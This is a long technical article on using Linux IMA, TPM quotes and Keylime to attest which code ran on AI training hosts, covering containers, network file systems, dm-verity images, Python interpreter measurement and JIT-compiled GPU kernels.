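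An earlier research system, Container-IMA, gave each container its own software register. Whenever any container loaded a new file, the kernel masked all the software registers with secrets, hashed them together and extended PCR 12 with the result. The work per file therefore grows with the number of containers. Ferro and colleagues describe Container-IMA as an early-stage system that lacks some core functions.

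Their own design also uses software registers, which they call namespace PCRs. When a container loads a file, the kernel adds a record to the container's log and extends the container's namespace PCR. It then adds a record containing that PCR's new value and the namespace's identifier to the host's log, and extends PCR 10 with this second record.

The toy hash used earlier, which joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97, shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, the identifier is left out, and the software register's value serves as the digest of the host's record:

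| Event | Training register | Temperature register | Record in the host's log | PCR 10 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot | 00 | 00 | 12 | 12 |
| Training container loads a file with digest 45 | 45 | 00 | 45 | 81 |
| Temperature container loads a file with digest 20 | 45 | 20 | 20 | 69 |
| Training container loads a file with digest 78 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 32 |

A verifier for the training team receives a quote of 32, the host's log and the training container's log. It replays the host's log and reaches 32, so it accepts the log's values. It then replays the two training records, 45 and 78, and gets 19, which matches the last value in the host's log for that container. If someone had removed the second training record, the replay would end at 45, which would not match. The only thing the verifier learns about the temperature collector's file is the number 20.

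The privacy is incomplete. A verifier can often use a neighbouring container's register values to guess what it is running, because containers started from the same public image load the same files in the same order. The host's log also shows how many containers are running and how active they are.

When a container closes, the kernel deletes its log. Nobody could then examine what the container loaded after its last check, so Ferro and colleagues propose that a program on the host save each log as its container closes. An operator who relies on this should confirm that a saved log exists for every container listed in the host's log.

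The design was tested on one small computer with a patched Linux 6.0 and a modified Keylime, using containers that continuously created new files. The time to record a file rose modestly and linearly with the number of containers, mainly because the containers had to wait for a shared lock. Replaying a second log added negligible delay compared with the TPM's quote, which took more than one second. An alternative that extended PCR 10 more than once per record was slightly slower to record files but used slightly less memory during checks.

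| Approach | Link to the TPM | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cgroup label on each record | PCR 10, through the ordinary log | Prototypes on patched kernels |
| Container-IMA | Additional registers, PCR 11 and PCR 12 | Early research system |
| IMA namespace patches | None | Fifteenth version in 2023, not in Linux |
| Namespace PCRs | PCR 10, through the host's log | Prototype on a patched kernel |

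All four need a modified kernel, which the operator of 4,096 hosts would have to maintain through every security update. A training cluster needs them less than a public cloud does, because one job usually occupies a whole host. If the only other containers are a few helpers that the operator chose, an ordinary kernel with one combined list of approved files works almost as well.

### When a file changes on the server

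Many clusters load their Python environments from a network file system such as NFS or a parallel file system that spreads data over many servers. IMA measures an unchanged file only once, so the log's usefulness depends on whether the kernel detects changes to files.

The kernel detects changes with i_version, a counter that the file system raises when a file changes. According to *ima_main.c*, the kernel source file with IMA's main functions, the kernel checks the counter when a program closes the file. If the counter has changed since the measurement, the kernel clears the file's flag and measures the file again at the next use. On file systems without the counter, the kernel now assumes that the file changed, according to a code comment in *ima: Record i_version of real_inode for change detection*. Originally, it measured such files only once.

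This check runs on the host where a program wrote to the file. Suppose the example node loads a library from shared storage at 11:00, and at 11:30 a colleague edits the file in place from another machine. No program on the example node wrote to the file, so the flag there remains set. A process that starts at 12:00 can load the new version without adding a record. The kernel measures the file again only after dropping its information about the file from memory, for example when someone remounts the file system.

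If the colleague instead replaces the library with a new file, as package managers normally do, the node's kernel measures it at first use.

A 2018 proposal, *ima: force the re-evaluation of files on untrusted file systems*, would have made the kernel measure files on untrusted file systems, such as FUSE and remote file systems, at every use. FUSE lets an ordinary program supply the contents of a file system, and container tools often use it to mount images. Linux adopted the rule for FUSE, except for mounts made inside a user namespace, but not for NFS.

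| Where the files are | When the kernel measures a file again |
| --- | --- |
| Local ext4 or Btrfs | After a program on this host changes it |
| Local XFS, Linux 6.13 or later | Possibly at every execution, changed or not |
| NFS | After a change from this host, but not after an edit in place elsewhere |
| FUSE, outside a user namespace | At every use |
| overlayfs | When the file underneath changes |
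| squashfs | Not while the image stays mounted |

The XFS behaviour is a side effect of other kernel changes. *ima: Fallback to a ctime guard without i_version updates* reports that the counter IMA saves for XFS stays at zero, so an update to a file's access time can look like a change. The extra measurements add no duplicate records, but they make the kernel hash the file again, which is slow for a one-gigabyte GPU library. A patch from January 2026, *ima: Detect changes to files via kstat changes rather than i_version*, proposes that IMA compare the value the file system itself reports and fall back to the time of the file's last change.

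When a container opens a file on overlayfs, the file is backed by another file in one of the layers. The kernel used to measure such files again at every access. *ima: detect changes to the backing overlay file* made it check instead whether the backing file's change counter, inode number or device has changed. All three matter because overlayfs copies a file to the writable directory when a program first modifies it, and the path then leads to a different backing file. Berger (2024) later refined the check for files that overlayfs has not yet copied.

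Squashfs packs a directory tree into one compressed, read-only file. Programs can't write to the mounted tree, so the kernel doesn't need to measure its contents twice. But if someone alters the packed file on the server, the kernel doesn't treat that as a change to the files inside.

Measuring files on a network file system also depends on trusting the server. IMA's designers treated a running machine's disk as trustworthy, but a compromised server could send approved bytes while the kernel computes the hash and different bytes when it later rereads the file. The kernel developer Bottomley argued that a tree of hashes, which lets a host check each part of a file as it arrives, would help operators who distrust their server, provided they are careful about how the host gets the top hash. IETF's *Integrity Measurement for Network File System version 4*, a draft standard for sending IMA's metadata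 with files over NFS, has expired.

The operator can avoid most of these cases by publishing each version of an environment in a new directory and making that directory read-only on the server. For a parallel file system with its own client software, it is safer to test whether IMA measures a file again after another host changes it. The operator can load a test library on one host, edit it in place from another, load it again on the first, and check the IMA log for a second record.

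### One hash for a whole image

Packing the environment into one image and protecting it with dm-verity, which Linux uses to check read-only file systems against a root hash, addresses both changes on the server and an untrusted server.

For a 20 GiB image, the build tool divides the data into 5,242,880 blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block, and the hashes fill 40,960 more blocks. The tool hashes those in turn, which gives 320 blocks, then 3, then 1. The hash of this last block is the root hash. The whole tree occupies about 161 MiB, less than 1% of the image.

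When a host reads a block from the image, the kernel hashes it and checks the result against the tree up to the root. The read fails if the block has changed, so the image can sit on a server that the operator doesn't trust. The kernel also reads only the blocks it needs, whereas IMA reads every measured file in full. If all 4,096 hosts use IMA to measure a one-gigabyte library over the network, the servers send about 4 terabytes.

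A container image mounted after boot cannot have its root hash on the kernel command line. One extra IMA rule records it instead:

    measure func=CRITICAL_DATA label=device-mapper template=ima-buf

With this rule, the kernel logs each protected device's configuration, including the root hash, as it sets the device up. The record also contains details that can differ between hosts, such as device numbers, so checking the whole record against a fixed hash would cause false alarms. A verifier has to extract the root hash and compare it with the approved one.

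| | Measuring files one by one | Image with dm-verity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values to approve for each release | One for every file | One root hash |
| Files covered | Those that a rule matches, once a program uses them | Every file in the image |
| What happens to an altered file | It runs, and the log gains a record if the kernel notices | The read fails |
| Evidence of which files the job loaded | Yes | No |
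| Changing one script | One new hash | A new image |

The root hash also covers scripts and configuration files regardless of which user the job runs as, unlike IMA's built-in rules. To withdraw an old PyTorch release, an operator removes one value from the policy instead of deleting many entries from a list of files.

The log shows that the host set up the image, but not that the job used it. Container runtimes usually add a writable layer on top, and the root hash does not cover files in that layer. The operator should therefore keep IMA's rules for programs and libraries. Exempting the image from these rules would save hashing time, but IMA would identify the image by its file-system type or identifier, and an administrator could give another image the same type or identifier.

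Because dm-verity blocks altered data, a damaged disk or faulty transfer can stop a job, just as an appraisal failure can. In the example cluster, dm-verity is best suited to the weekly release of PyTorch and the GPU libraries. Research code changes 40 times a day, so it is more practical to put train.py in a separate small image with its own root hash in each signed release.

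## Measuring Python and other interpreted code

IMA's rules for programs and libraries cover machine code, which the processor runs directly. A Python script is text that the Python interpreter reads and executes, and whether IMA records it depends partly on how someone starts it.

### Two ways to start train.py

On the example node, a researcher could start the job with either of these commands:

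    ./train.py
    python3.12 train.py

The first command executes train.py directly. The kernel opens the script, reads the interpreter's path from the first line, and starts the interpreter with the script as its argument. The BPRM_CHECK hook runs for both files, so the log gains a record for each. The second command executes Python and passes train.py as an argument. The kernel records the interpreter, but when Python opens train.py, the kernel treats that as an ordinary read.

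Under the execution rules alone, the second command therefore leaves the same interpreter record as any other Python script. If something has already used that interpreter since boot, the command adds no record to the log.

Training jobs nearly always use the second form. PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, is a small Python script that people run directly, so IMA records it. But torchrun then starts one Python process per GPU and passes each one train.py as an argument. The --no-python option makes torchrun run the script directly instead. If the build marks train.py as executable and puts the interpreter's path on the first line, IMA records the script for any user under the ordinary BPRM_CHECK rule. This change is easy to make, but it covers only one file, and a training job loads thousands.

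### What a training job loads

| What the job loads | How Python gets it | Rule that records it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| train.py | Opens and reads it | BPRM_CHECK if someone runs it directly, otherwise FILE_CHECK |
| Imported modules (.py files) | Reads them if no valid cached version exists | FILE_CHECK |
| Cached bytecode (.pyc files) | Reads it in place of the source | FILE_CHECK |
| Compiled extension modules | Maps them into memory | MMAP_CHECK |
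| Configuration files | Reads them as text | FILE_CHECK |
| Notebook cells | Receives them over a network connection | None |
| Code in a pickled checkpoint | Reads it along with the weights | FILE_CHECK, as one hash for the whole file |

The built-in tcb policy applies FILE_CHECK only to files that root reads, and root inside a container counts only if the container runtime hasn't mapped it to an ordinary user on the host. The sample policy in Keylime's documentation has rules for programs, libraries and kernel modules but none for file reads, so a node that uses it will have no record of a script passed to an interpreter, even when the job runs as root.

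When Python first imports a module, it compiles the source into bytecode, which loads faster, and saves the result as a .pyc file. At the next import, it compares the source file's size and modification time with the values in the .pyc file. If they match, Python loads the .pyc file without opening the source. The log of a healthy node can therefore contain the .pyc file's hash but not the hash of the .py file that the reviewers read. A runtime policy that lists only source files will fail such a node. The operator may be tempted to exclude the cache directories, but they contain the code that ran.

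Bytecode can also cause false alarms on the second run. If the first job finds no cache and the directory is writable, Python writes the .pyc files. The next job reads them, and the log gains thousands of records for files that no build produced. The operator can avoid both problems by compiling all the modules while building the image, adding the .pyc hashes to the policy, and mounting the image read-only. Python can also store a hash of the source in the .pyc file in place of the modification time, so that a rebuild at a different time doesn't change the file.

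A line of YAML in a configuration file can change the dataset or the learning rate, even though the file contains no code in the usual sense. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping the safety filters of a deployed model in separate configuration files so that IMA can measure each one, and the same reasoning applies to training settings. The IMA log does not include arguments or environment variables, so it does not record a learning rate that a researcher types on the command line.

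A notebook is a document in which people write and run code in pieces called cells. The browser sends a cell's text to a running Python process, which compiles it in memory. The saved notebook is a separate file and may differ from what the person ran. No IMA rule can record the cells, because the code never comes from a file.

Loading a checkpoint saved with pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and an instruction may import a module and call a function in it. Spina and colleagues advise treating model weights as data, because the files can exceed 100 GB and IMA would take too long to hash them. In their scheme, the host checks the weights through authenticated encryption, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. Their advice assumes that the file contains only data. If a pickled checkpoint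 decrypts successfully, the file is the one the key holder encrypted, including any code in it.

Data-only formats remove the problem because they contain nothing to execute. The safetensors format, for example, stores only numbers and a short header. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has accepted only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a limited list of other types unless the caller turns the restriction off.

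### Measuring what the job reads

The most direct remedy needs only new IMA rules. According to the IMA documentation's *policy syntax* page, the FILE_CHECK hook fires when a program opens a file. A rule for the training job's user, here number 5001 on the host, would record every file the job opens for reading:

    measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=5001

Suppose the job opens 6,000 source, bytecode and settings files as it starts. A record with a SHA-256 digest and a 100-byte path takes about 200 bytes, so these files add 1.2 MB to the log, which held 640 records after the node booted. Eight Python processes on one host open the same files, but the kernel records each file once. If each new record took 5.4 milliseconds, as in the 2004 prototype, the job would take about 32 seconds longer to start, which an operator could accept.

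But the same rule also matches the training data. A host that read a dataset of ten million separate image files would add about 2 GB of records to kernel memory, where they stay until the next reboot. At 5.4 milliseconds each, creating the records alone would take 15 hours. Large files also cause delays, because a job that needs a few samples from a 50 GB file must wait for the kernel to hash the whole file. The node would also fail its next check, because the runtime policy has no hashes for data.

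The operator therefore has to separate code from data, and IMA's rules offer little help. The rule grammar in the IMA documentation has conditions for the user, the file's owner, the file system and the security labels, but none for the file's name, so an operator cannot write a rule for files ending in .py. The kernel also cannot distinguish reading code from reading data, since opening train.py and opening a shard of training text are the same operation.

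SELinux labels are the best available substitute. An operator can label the code and measure only that:

    measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ obj_type=train_code_t

or label the data and measure everything else that the job reads:

    dont_measure func=FILE_CHECK obj_type=train_data_t
    measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=5001

The type names are invented. If someone installs a module without the label, the first version doesn't record it and the node passes. The second version records unlabelled files, which probably causes false alarms, but an operator can investigate them. That makes it safer, though it takes longer to tune. openSUSE's *Notes about the IMA policy* describes an example for use with Keylime that works like the second version. It starts from the tcb policy and uses SELinux file types to exclude files that change constantly, such as logs, lock files and temporary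 files.

Container runtimes on SELinux systems usually give every file in a container's own file tree the same label. Labels can therefore distinguish the image from the data directories that the runtime mounts into it, which suits a training node, but they can't distinguish one file in the image from another.

For large files that never change, the kernel can log the fs-verity digest instead. The IMA documentation gives a rule for it:

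    measure func=FILE_CHECK digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2

With this rule, the kernel doesn't have to read the whole file. The operator should limit the rule to a file system or label where every file has an fs-verity digest, because for any other file the kernel logs a hash of zeros, which doesn't identify the contents. The reference values also have to be fs-verity digests, which differ from plain SHA-256 hashes of the same files.

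Even with well-tuned labels, a Python module in a directory of training data gets the same label as the data, and Python can import it like any other module. Only the interpreter can distinguish loading a file as code from reading it as data.

### The execveat check

Linux lets an interpreter pass that knowledge on. In *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, the kernel developer Salaün wrote that the aim was for running a script directly to have the same result as passing it to an interpreter. The idea came from CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system that had used its own version for more than a decade, and Salaün posted the first patches for the main kernel in 2018. His slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier designs before the present one, which entered Linux 6.14.

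The present design adds a flag, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, to execveat, a system call that normally runs a program. With the flag, the kernel performs its checks as if it were going to run the file and then stops. For train.py the sequence would be:

1. The researcher runs python3.12 train.py, and the kernel records the interpreter as usual.
2. Python opens train.py and receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file.
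3. Before reading the script, Python makes this call:

       execveat(fd, "", argv, envp, AT_EMPTY_PATH | AT_EXECVE_CHECK)

4. The kernel checks the file's permissions and the options of the file system it is on.
5. The kernel calls IMA, which applies its BPRM_CHECK rules to the script, hashes it, adds a record to the log and extends PCR 10.
6. The call returns zero if the kernel would have allowed the file to run, and an error otherwise.
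7. Python reads the script from the same descriptor and runs it.

If Python passed a path instead of the descriptor in step 3, someone could put another file at that path between the check and the read.

Step 5 comes from the *ima* patch that Zohar and Sassu wrote in December 2024. It needs no new rules, because the ordinary rule for programs also records scripts. That rule covers every user, while the built-in read rules cover only root. Datasets don't appear in the log because Python makes the call only for files it is about to run. The patch also gives failed appraisals of scripts their own audit message, since the kernel cannot enforce the result and leaves that to the interpreter.

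The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page defines two settings for that enforcement. They are flags on a process, and a service manager or container runtime can set and lock them. An adapted interpreter should always make the call, then decide what to do with the answer according to the flags:

| Restrict files | Deny interactive | What the interpreter does |
| --- | --- | --- |
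| Off | Off | Runs everything and ignores the answer (the default) |
| On | Off | Refuses scripts that fail the check, but accepts typed commands |
| Off | On | Runs all script files, but refuses typed commands |
| On | On | Refuses both |

With both settings off, as they are by default, Python still triggers IMA, but the log misses any script that lacks the executable mark. The kernel checks permissions in step 4, before it calls IMA, so such a script fails there and never reaches step 5. Python ignores the failure and runs the script anyway. Python packages normally install their modules without the executable mark, so most of a training environment would be missing from the log. The build has to mark every module and .pyc file as executable, and even an operator who only wants measurement should then turn on the file restriction. Python will refuse any file that fails step 4, so anything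 it runs from a file will have gone through IMA.

The second setting covers code that has no file, such as commands typed at a Python prompt or included on the command line. Salaün argued that a secure system should refuse such code because the kernel can't reliably identify its origin. That restriction is reasonable for a long training run, but it would be unworkable on hosts for short experiments, where researchers use notebooks all day.

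### Support in Python and the shells

All of this depends on the interpreter making the call, which an unmodified interpreter never does. The kernel cannot distinguish an interpreter that skipped the check from a program that merely read some text. The verifier can identify such an interpreter indirectly, because the log contains its hash. If the runtime policy approves only a Python build that makes the call, any other build fails. The policy must then leave out every interpreter that lacks the feature, including the shells and Perl, which most Linux images contain.

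Kernel support is further along than interpreter support. openEuler's *Script execution control* adds the flag and the IMA measurement to that Linux distribution's older 5.10 kernel. The kernel's example of a cooperating interpreter, in *samples/check-exec*, is a toy named inc that can only set a counter and add to it.

*Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a post on the project's forum, proposed IMA support for Python. The poster had found an open issue for Perl and nothing for Bash. A developer of CPython, the standard version of Python, replied that adding such checks to the main project was not being considered, partly because users would expect a completeness "which we're not staffed to promise". The developer suggested that anyone who needs the checks build a modified interpreter using Python's audit hooks. CLIP OS has patches for Python, Perl, Bash and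 Java, but they use its older mechanism.

Some groundwork continued in June, when Soss (2026) proposed in *add execveat syscall wrapper* that musl, a C library used by many small container images, include a function for the execveat system call. Programs can make the call without this function, so its absence was never the main obstacle.

A script can change after the kernel hashes it in step 5 and before Python reads it in step 7. The log then contains the approved hash, but Python runs different code. To prevent this, Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting an interpreter block writes to a script while using it. Brauner refused to add this to the kernel's file interface and told the proposers to "change the apps". Salaün replied that he knew of no way to get the same guarantee from outside the kernel.

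For measurement, Sassu suggested a smaller fix, which is for IMA to extend one of its existing checks to BPRM_CHECK. IMA already records a violation when one process writes to a file that another has open for reading. It skips this check for programs because the kernel normally blocks writes to a running program, but scripts have no such protection. This hardly matters on the example node, because nobody can write to a file in a read-only image with a root hash.

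In the same discussion, the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski objected that the call doesn't specify which language the caller expects. The kernel's decision to approve a file is the same whether Python or Bash will interpret it. Keeping a single interpreter in the image reduces this problem, but shells are hard to remove from a training image because many start-up scripts need them.

### Measuring from inside the interpreter

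The forum reply points to the third remedy, in which the interpreter records the code it runs. Python has had audit hooks since version 3.8. The interpreter raises an event at certain points, such as when it imports a module, compiles source text or runs a code object, and calls every function registered as a hook. A hook can log the event or stop the operation by raising an error. C programs can register hooks before Python starts, and Python code has no supported way to remove them.

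A companion function, io.open_code, opens files that Python is going to run as code. By default it works like an ordinary open, but whoever builds the interpreter can replace it. An operator could therefore put the execveat check in the replacement and get the IMA records described above without waiting for a change to CPython. This seems the most practical route for a cluster that already builds its own Python, though the operator would have to maintain a small amount of C code and repeat the tests with each new Python version.

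Hooks can also record things that file rules cannot. The compile event includes the source text, so a hook can hash a notebook cell before it runs. Another event fires whenever Python looks up a function or class while loading a pickle file, and it includes the name. A hook can therefore refuse a checkpoint that refers to anything outside a short list of allowed names. IMA cannot do this because it has only one hash for the whole file.

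Python's hooks cover only the places where Python raises events. In March 2026 the Python project disclosed that one import path, for an older kind of .pyc file, did not use io.open_code, so hooks for that event did not fire. The project rated the flaw medium, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-2297* (2026) links to the fixes. Operators who relied on io.open_code for measurement could have had an incomplete log while every check passed. It is worth combining hooks with an IMA read rule, which would have recorded the same files because the kernel doesn't depend on which Python function opened them.

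A hook's output also needs protection, because the hook runs in the same process as the training code, and a log kept in that process's memory is only as trustworthy as the process. *SBOM.EXE* (2024) describes two earlier Java systems, RIM4J and JMF, in which an application sends hashes of its classes to a client on request. The client has to trust the application to send the correct hashes.

In *Userspace Software Integrity Measurement*, Eckel and Riemann (2021) describe USIM, a C library that an interpreter calls to measure an event, log it and extend a TPM register. A separate service handles requests from several programs at once. They built the library into the Java Virtual Machine, which then measured Java classes, and reported negligible overhead. They argued that other interpreters could adopt it easily, though the one they integrated was Java's.

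As with IMA, if the interpreter extends the register before running a piece of code, that code can't remove its own record. It can still prevent later records from being made, so the log may be unreliable after the first record of malicious code.

The main engineering problem is that the TPM is slow. Eckel and Riemann developed a way to log very frequent events with one, which a Python job would also need. One general approach is to hash many events together and extend a TPM register once, but code that runs before the extension could remove its own record from the batch. A training job could avoid most of this trade-off by extending the register before it runs train.py and again after the imports, when events become rare.

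Mao and Chang (2025) point out in *PDRIMA* that USIM and similar extensions still depend on a correct kernel. An operator also needs a verifier that can replay the second log and compare it with a second list of reference values, but Keylime's runtime policy has no field for such a log.

### Whether a measured interpreter and a read-only image are enough

Many operators will ask whether they need any of this. On the example node, the log already identifies the interpreter, and the root hashes of two read-only images fix the libraries and train.py. The argument is that if the interpreter and all of its code are known, so is the job's behaviour.

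*Attestable Audit* (2026) makes a similar inference from less evidence. In its example, a vendor runs a secret script on a server with IMA, and an auditor certifies the script's properties. The vendor presents the script's log entry with a TPM quote, and the paper concludes that "these prove the digest of the running script". That is too strong as a general claim. If IMA has only execution rules, a script passed to an interpreter produces no entry. Under a read rule, any program that opens the file creates an entry, including a nightly backup. The log doesn't record which hook caused an entry, so a verifier can't tell whether the script was run or only copied. The entry also covers a single file, while most Python programs import others.

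The read-only images avoid the last of these problems, since they cover every module. What they leave open is whatever Python takes in from outside:

| What Python takes in | Do the images cover it? | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modules in the image | Yes | None needed |
| Modules in the user's home directory or on shared storage | No | Python's isolated mode, which ignores the user's own package directory and Python's environment variables |
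| Command-line settings | No | Settings files in the image |
| Pickled checkpoints | No | A data-only format |
| Notebook cells and typed commands | No | No interactive sessions on hosts for long runs |
| Python files that a library downloads with a model | No | Blocked network access, plus a read rule |
| Changes to memory after the program starts | No | Measures outside IMA's file log |

For the last row, *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in Linux games, reports tests confirming that IMA does not measure a process's memory after launch.

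The log doesn't show whether the operator applied these countermeasures. Isolated mode is set on Python's command line, which IMA does not record. The operator can put the full command in a launch script inside the image and run the script directly, so that IMA records it. The log then shows that someone has run the approved launcher since boot, but a person with access to the host could also have started Python without it, and the interpreter's hash would be the same.

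For an operator worried about a forgotten debugging patch or an edited library, measuring the interpreter and the two images is nearly enough, and it takes much less work than modifying Python. An intruder who can start processes on the host has more ways to avoid measurement. In that case a read rule for the job's user helps a good deal, because it logs any module from outside the images. An outside auditor has the hardest case, because the company under audit chooses the launch command, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor would want both the read rule and an interpreter that makes the execveat check with both restrictions locked on.

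### Behavioural monitoring

In their MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues list the limits of IMA for interpreted code among the challenges for AI workloads. They note that AI inference pipelines often use languages such as Python and Node.js, in which a program may load code dynamically, compile it at runtime or fetch it over the network. IMA works best for compiled programs and files that the operator deploys in advance, and they warn that "dynamically loaded scripts and runtime-generated code may not be captured". They advise operators to add behavioural monitoring, but do not discuss read rules or the execveat check.

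This warning is in tension with the draft's second layer of evidence, which covers software images and relies on IMA to show that a machine has loaded no executable artifacts outside the approved baseline. According to the draft, IMA records programs, shared libraries, kernel modules and firmware at boot. A Python module is none of these, so for a Python workload the guarantee is much narrower than it sounds unless the IMA policy also measures reads.

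Behavioural monitoring compares what a process does with a profile of what it should do. The draft calls for sensors based on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The sensors record new process launches, outbound network connections and each process's mix of system calls, and optionally the names it looks up on the network. The verifier combines this data with new IMA records, every 60 seconds by default.

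The profile for a training node could be unusually strict, because the job reads from two or three file systems, connects to the other 4,095 hosts and starts the same processes every time. If a module from outside the images opened a connection to an unknown address or launched a shell, the sensors would probably detect it, even if IMA had no record of the file.

According to the draft, an adversary who stays within the profile will not trigger an alert, and the sensors do not inspect the contents of traffic on permitted connections. This is a serious limit when the question is which code trained a model. The replacement train.py from 09:40 trains on different data, but it opens files on the same shared storage, makes the same system calls and sends the same volume of traffic between hosts as the approved version. A profile built from earlier runs would very likely accept it. A read rule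 would put the new script's hash in the log when the job starts at 10:00.

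## Code compiled during the run or held only in memory

With a read rule for the job's user, the example node's log has a hash for every script and module that Python opens from disk. The log still doesn't cover all the machine code the node ran. PyTorch can translate parts of a model into new GPU kernels while the job runs, and several of its libraries generate their own processor code. Some of this code never exists as a file, and some goes into a disk cache that later jobs read.

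### Load-time and runtime integrity

IMA deals only with load-time integrity, which concerns the bytes of a program, library or script when the kernel read them in. It does not cover runtime integrity, which concerns what is in memory now. The names are confusing because the "runtime" in runtime measurement and in Keylime's runtime policy means only that the loading happens after boot, and neither involves looking at memory.

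Suppose the example node loads an approved library at 10:00. At 10:02, a compiler inside that library writes a new function into memory and runs it. The log is correct and complete, but no list of approved files could contain the new function.

| Code on the example node | Kind of integrity | What the IMA log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU code built into PyTorch's libraries | Load-time | The hash of the whole library |
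| GPU kernel that the job has just compiled | Runtime | The compiler's own files, nothing about the result |
| GPU kernel from a cache on disk | Load-time | A file hash, if a read rule applies |
| Program or library on a memory-backed file system | Load-time | Nothing under the tcb policy |
| Processor code from a JIT compiler | Runtime | The compiler's own files, nothing about the result |
| eBPF program | Load-time | The tool that loaded it, and sometimes its file |
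| Code altered in memory after loading | Runtime | Nothing |

### How a training job makes GPU kernels

NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes two forms of GPU code. PTX is an assembly language for a virtual GPU, and a cubin is machine code for a particular generation of real GPUs. A compiled library such as PyTorch's can contain both, and IMA's hash of the library covers them. A cubin built for hardware version 8.6 also runs on 8.9, but not on 8.0 or 9.0. If the library has no suitable cubin, the driver compiles the PTX when the program loads it (JIT compilation). An old PyTorch release on a new GPU generation may therefore run machine code that the vendor never built, while the library's hash stays the same.

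PyTorch can also write new kernels. When a researcher wraps a model in torch.compile, the job goes through these steps:

1. PyTorch captures the model's operations as a graph the first time they run.
2. Its compiler, Inductor, combines operations and writes kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code.
3. The Triton compiler translates each kernel through several intermediate forms into PTX and then into a cubin.
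4. Triton runs a C compiler to build a small library, called a stub, that talks to the CUDA driver (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs), and Python loads it.
5. The stub passes the cubin to the driver, which copies it into GPU memory.

JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, uses a compiler called XLA. According to NVIDIA, XLA also translates programs into PTX and GPU machine code.

Compilation is slow, so each of these systems can save its results:

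| Compiler | Default cache location | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | /tmp/torchinductor_ plus the user's name | Includes Triton's files; can also share entries through a Redis database |
| Triton on its own | ~/.triton/cache | One directory per kernel |
| XLA, through JAX | None until the user sets one | Shared storage for jobs on several nodes |
| CUDA driver | ~/.nv/ComputeCache | Up to 1 GiB; a driver upgrade invalidates it |

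The PyTorch locations come from Ulgen and Larsen, in *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, and the driver's from NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*.

Triton names each cache directory with a SHA-256 hash. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists the hash's inputs as the compiler's version and core files, the kernel's source, the GPU type, the compilation options and certain environment variables. The hash doesn't cover the compiled binary, so the name stays valid if someone damages or replaces that binary. Triton loads a cached kernel "without any additional checks" when the signature (the kernel's list of argument types, not a cryptographic signature) and arguments match, according to Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026). PyTorch checks that the versions and the GPU match, according to Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*.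 This protects against stale entries but not altered ones.

### Which rule records a cached kernel

Triton reads a cached cubin like any other data file and hands the bytes to the driver. The main processor never executes the file, so the BPRM_CHECK and MMAP_CHECK hooks don't fire, and only FILE_CHECK can record it. What the log contains then depends on the policy and on where the cache is:

| IMA policy | Cache on disk | Cache on tmpfs |
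| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for programs, libraries and modules only | No record | No record |
| tcb | Record if the job runs as root | No record |
| Read rule for the job's user | Record | No record if the tmpfs exclusion comes first |

The last column matters because PyTorch puts its cache in /tmp, which several Linux distributions keep on tmpfs. In a container, /tmp is usually part of the writable layer, unless the runtime mounts a tmpfs there.

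Python maps the stub as a library, so MMAP_CHECK records it if the cache is on disk. With only the rules for programs, libraries and modules, a node could fail attestation because a harmless stub has an unlisted hash, while the log would not record the kernel that does the arithmetic.

When PyTorch loads a kernel from a Redis database, the kernel arrives over the network and IMA has no file to hash. PyTorch then saves a copy to the local disk and uses it in later runs, so a read rule may record the kernel only on its second use.

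Even a complete set of these records covers only files on the host. No IMA hook fires when the driver copies a kernel into GPU memory or launches it, so the log can't show which kernels the GPUs executed or whether the copies in GPU memory are intact. GPU attestation doesn't provide this information either. The signed report that Spina and colleagues describe for GPUs in confidential-computing mode gives the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether the mode is on. Evidence of what the GPU does, such as its memory access patterns, depends on vendors' telemetry, which Spina and colleagues say is not yet standardised.

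### Inferring the output from the compiler

An operator could measure what made the kernels instead of the kernels themselves. Write a compiled kernel as

    K = C(s, o, e, g)

where C is the compiler, s the source code, o the options, e the environment settings and g the GPU model. If C always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the verifier knows all of them, then it also knows K.

Measuring a compiler and the source files it reads takes little time. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel as root, under rules that measured every program executed and every file root read. IMA added no noticeable time, even in what they called an unrealistic stress test.

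The options and settings are harder to establish because they don't appear in the IMA log. For example, TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE, a debugging setting, makes Triton replace one of its intermediate results with a file the user supplies. The GPU kernel would then be different even though the compiler and source had approved hashes. An approved launch script can clear such environment variables before it starts the job.

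The compilers are also not fully deterministic. With autotuning on, PyTorch generates several versions of a kernel, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. If a model has 20 kernels, each with two versions of almost equal speed, small variations in timing allow 2^20, or about a million, legitimate sets of kernels across the cluster. A verifier that compares one hash for the whole cache would need to approve every set. If it compares kernels one by one, it needs only 40 hashes, but the operator has to find them all. It is simpler to tune once on a build host and distribute the tuning choices, which PyTorch's portable cache format (Mega-Cache) includes.

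According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, the compiler's input for some functions contains a memory address that changes between runs, even if the computation and hardware are the same. A verifier therefore can't match that input against a fixed hash.

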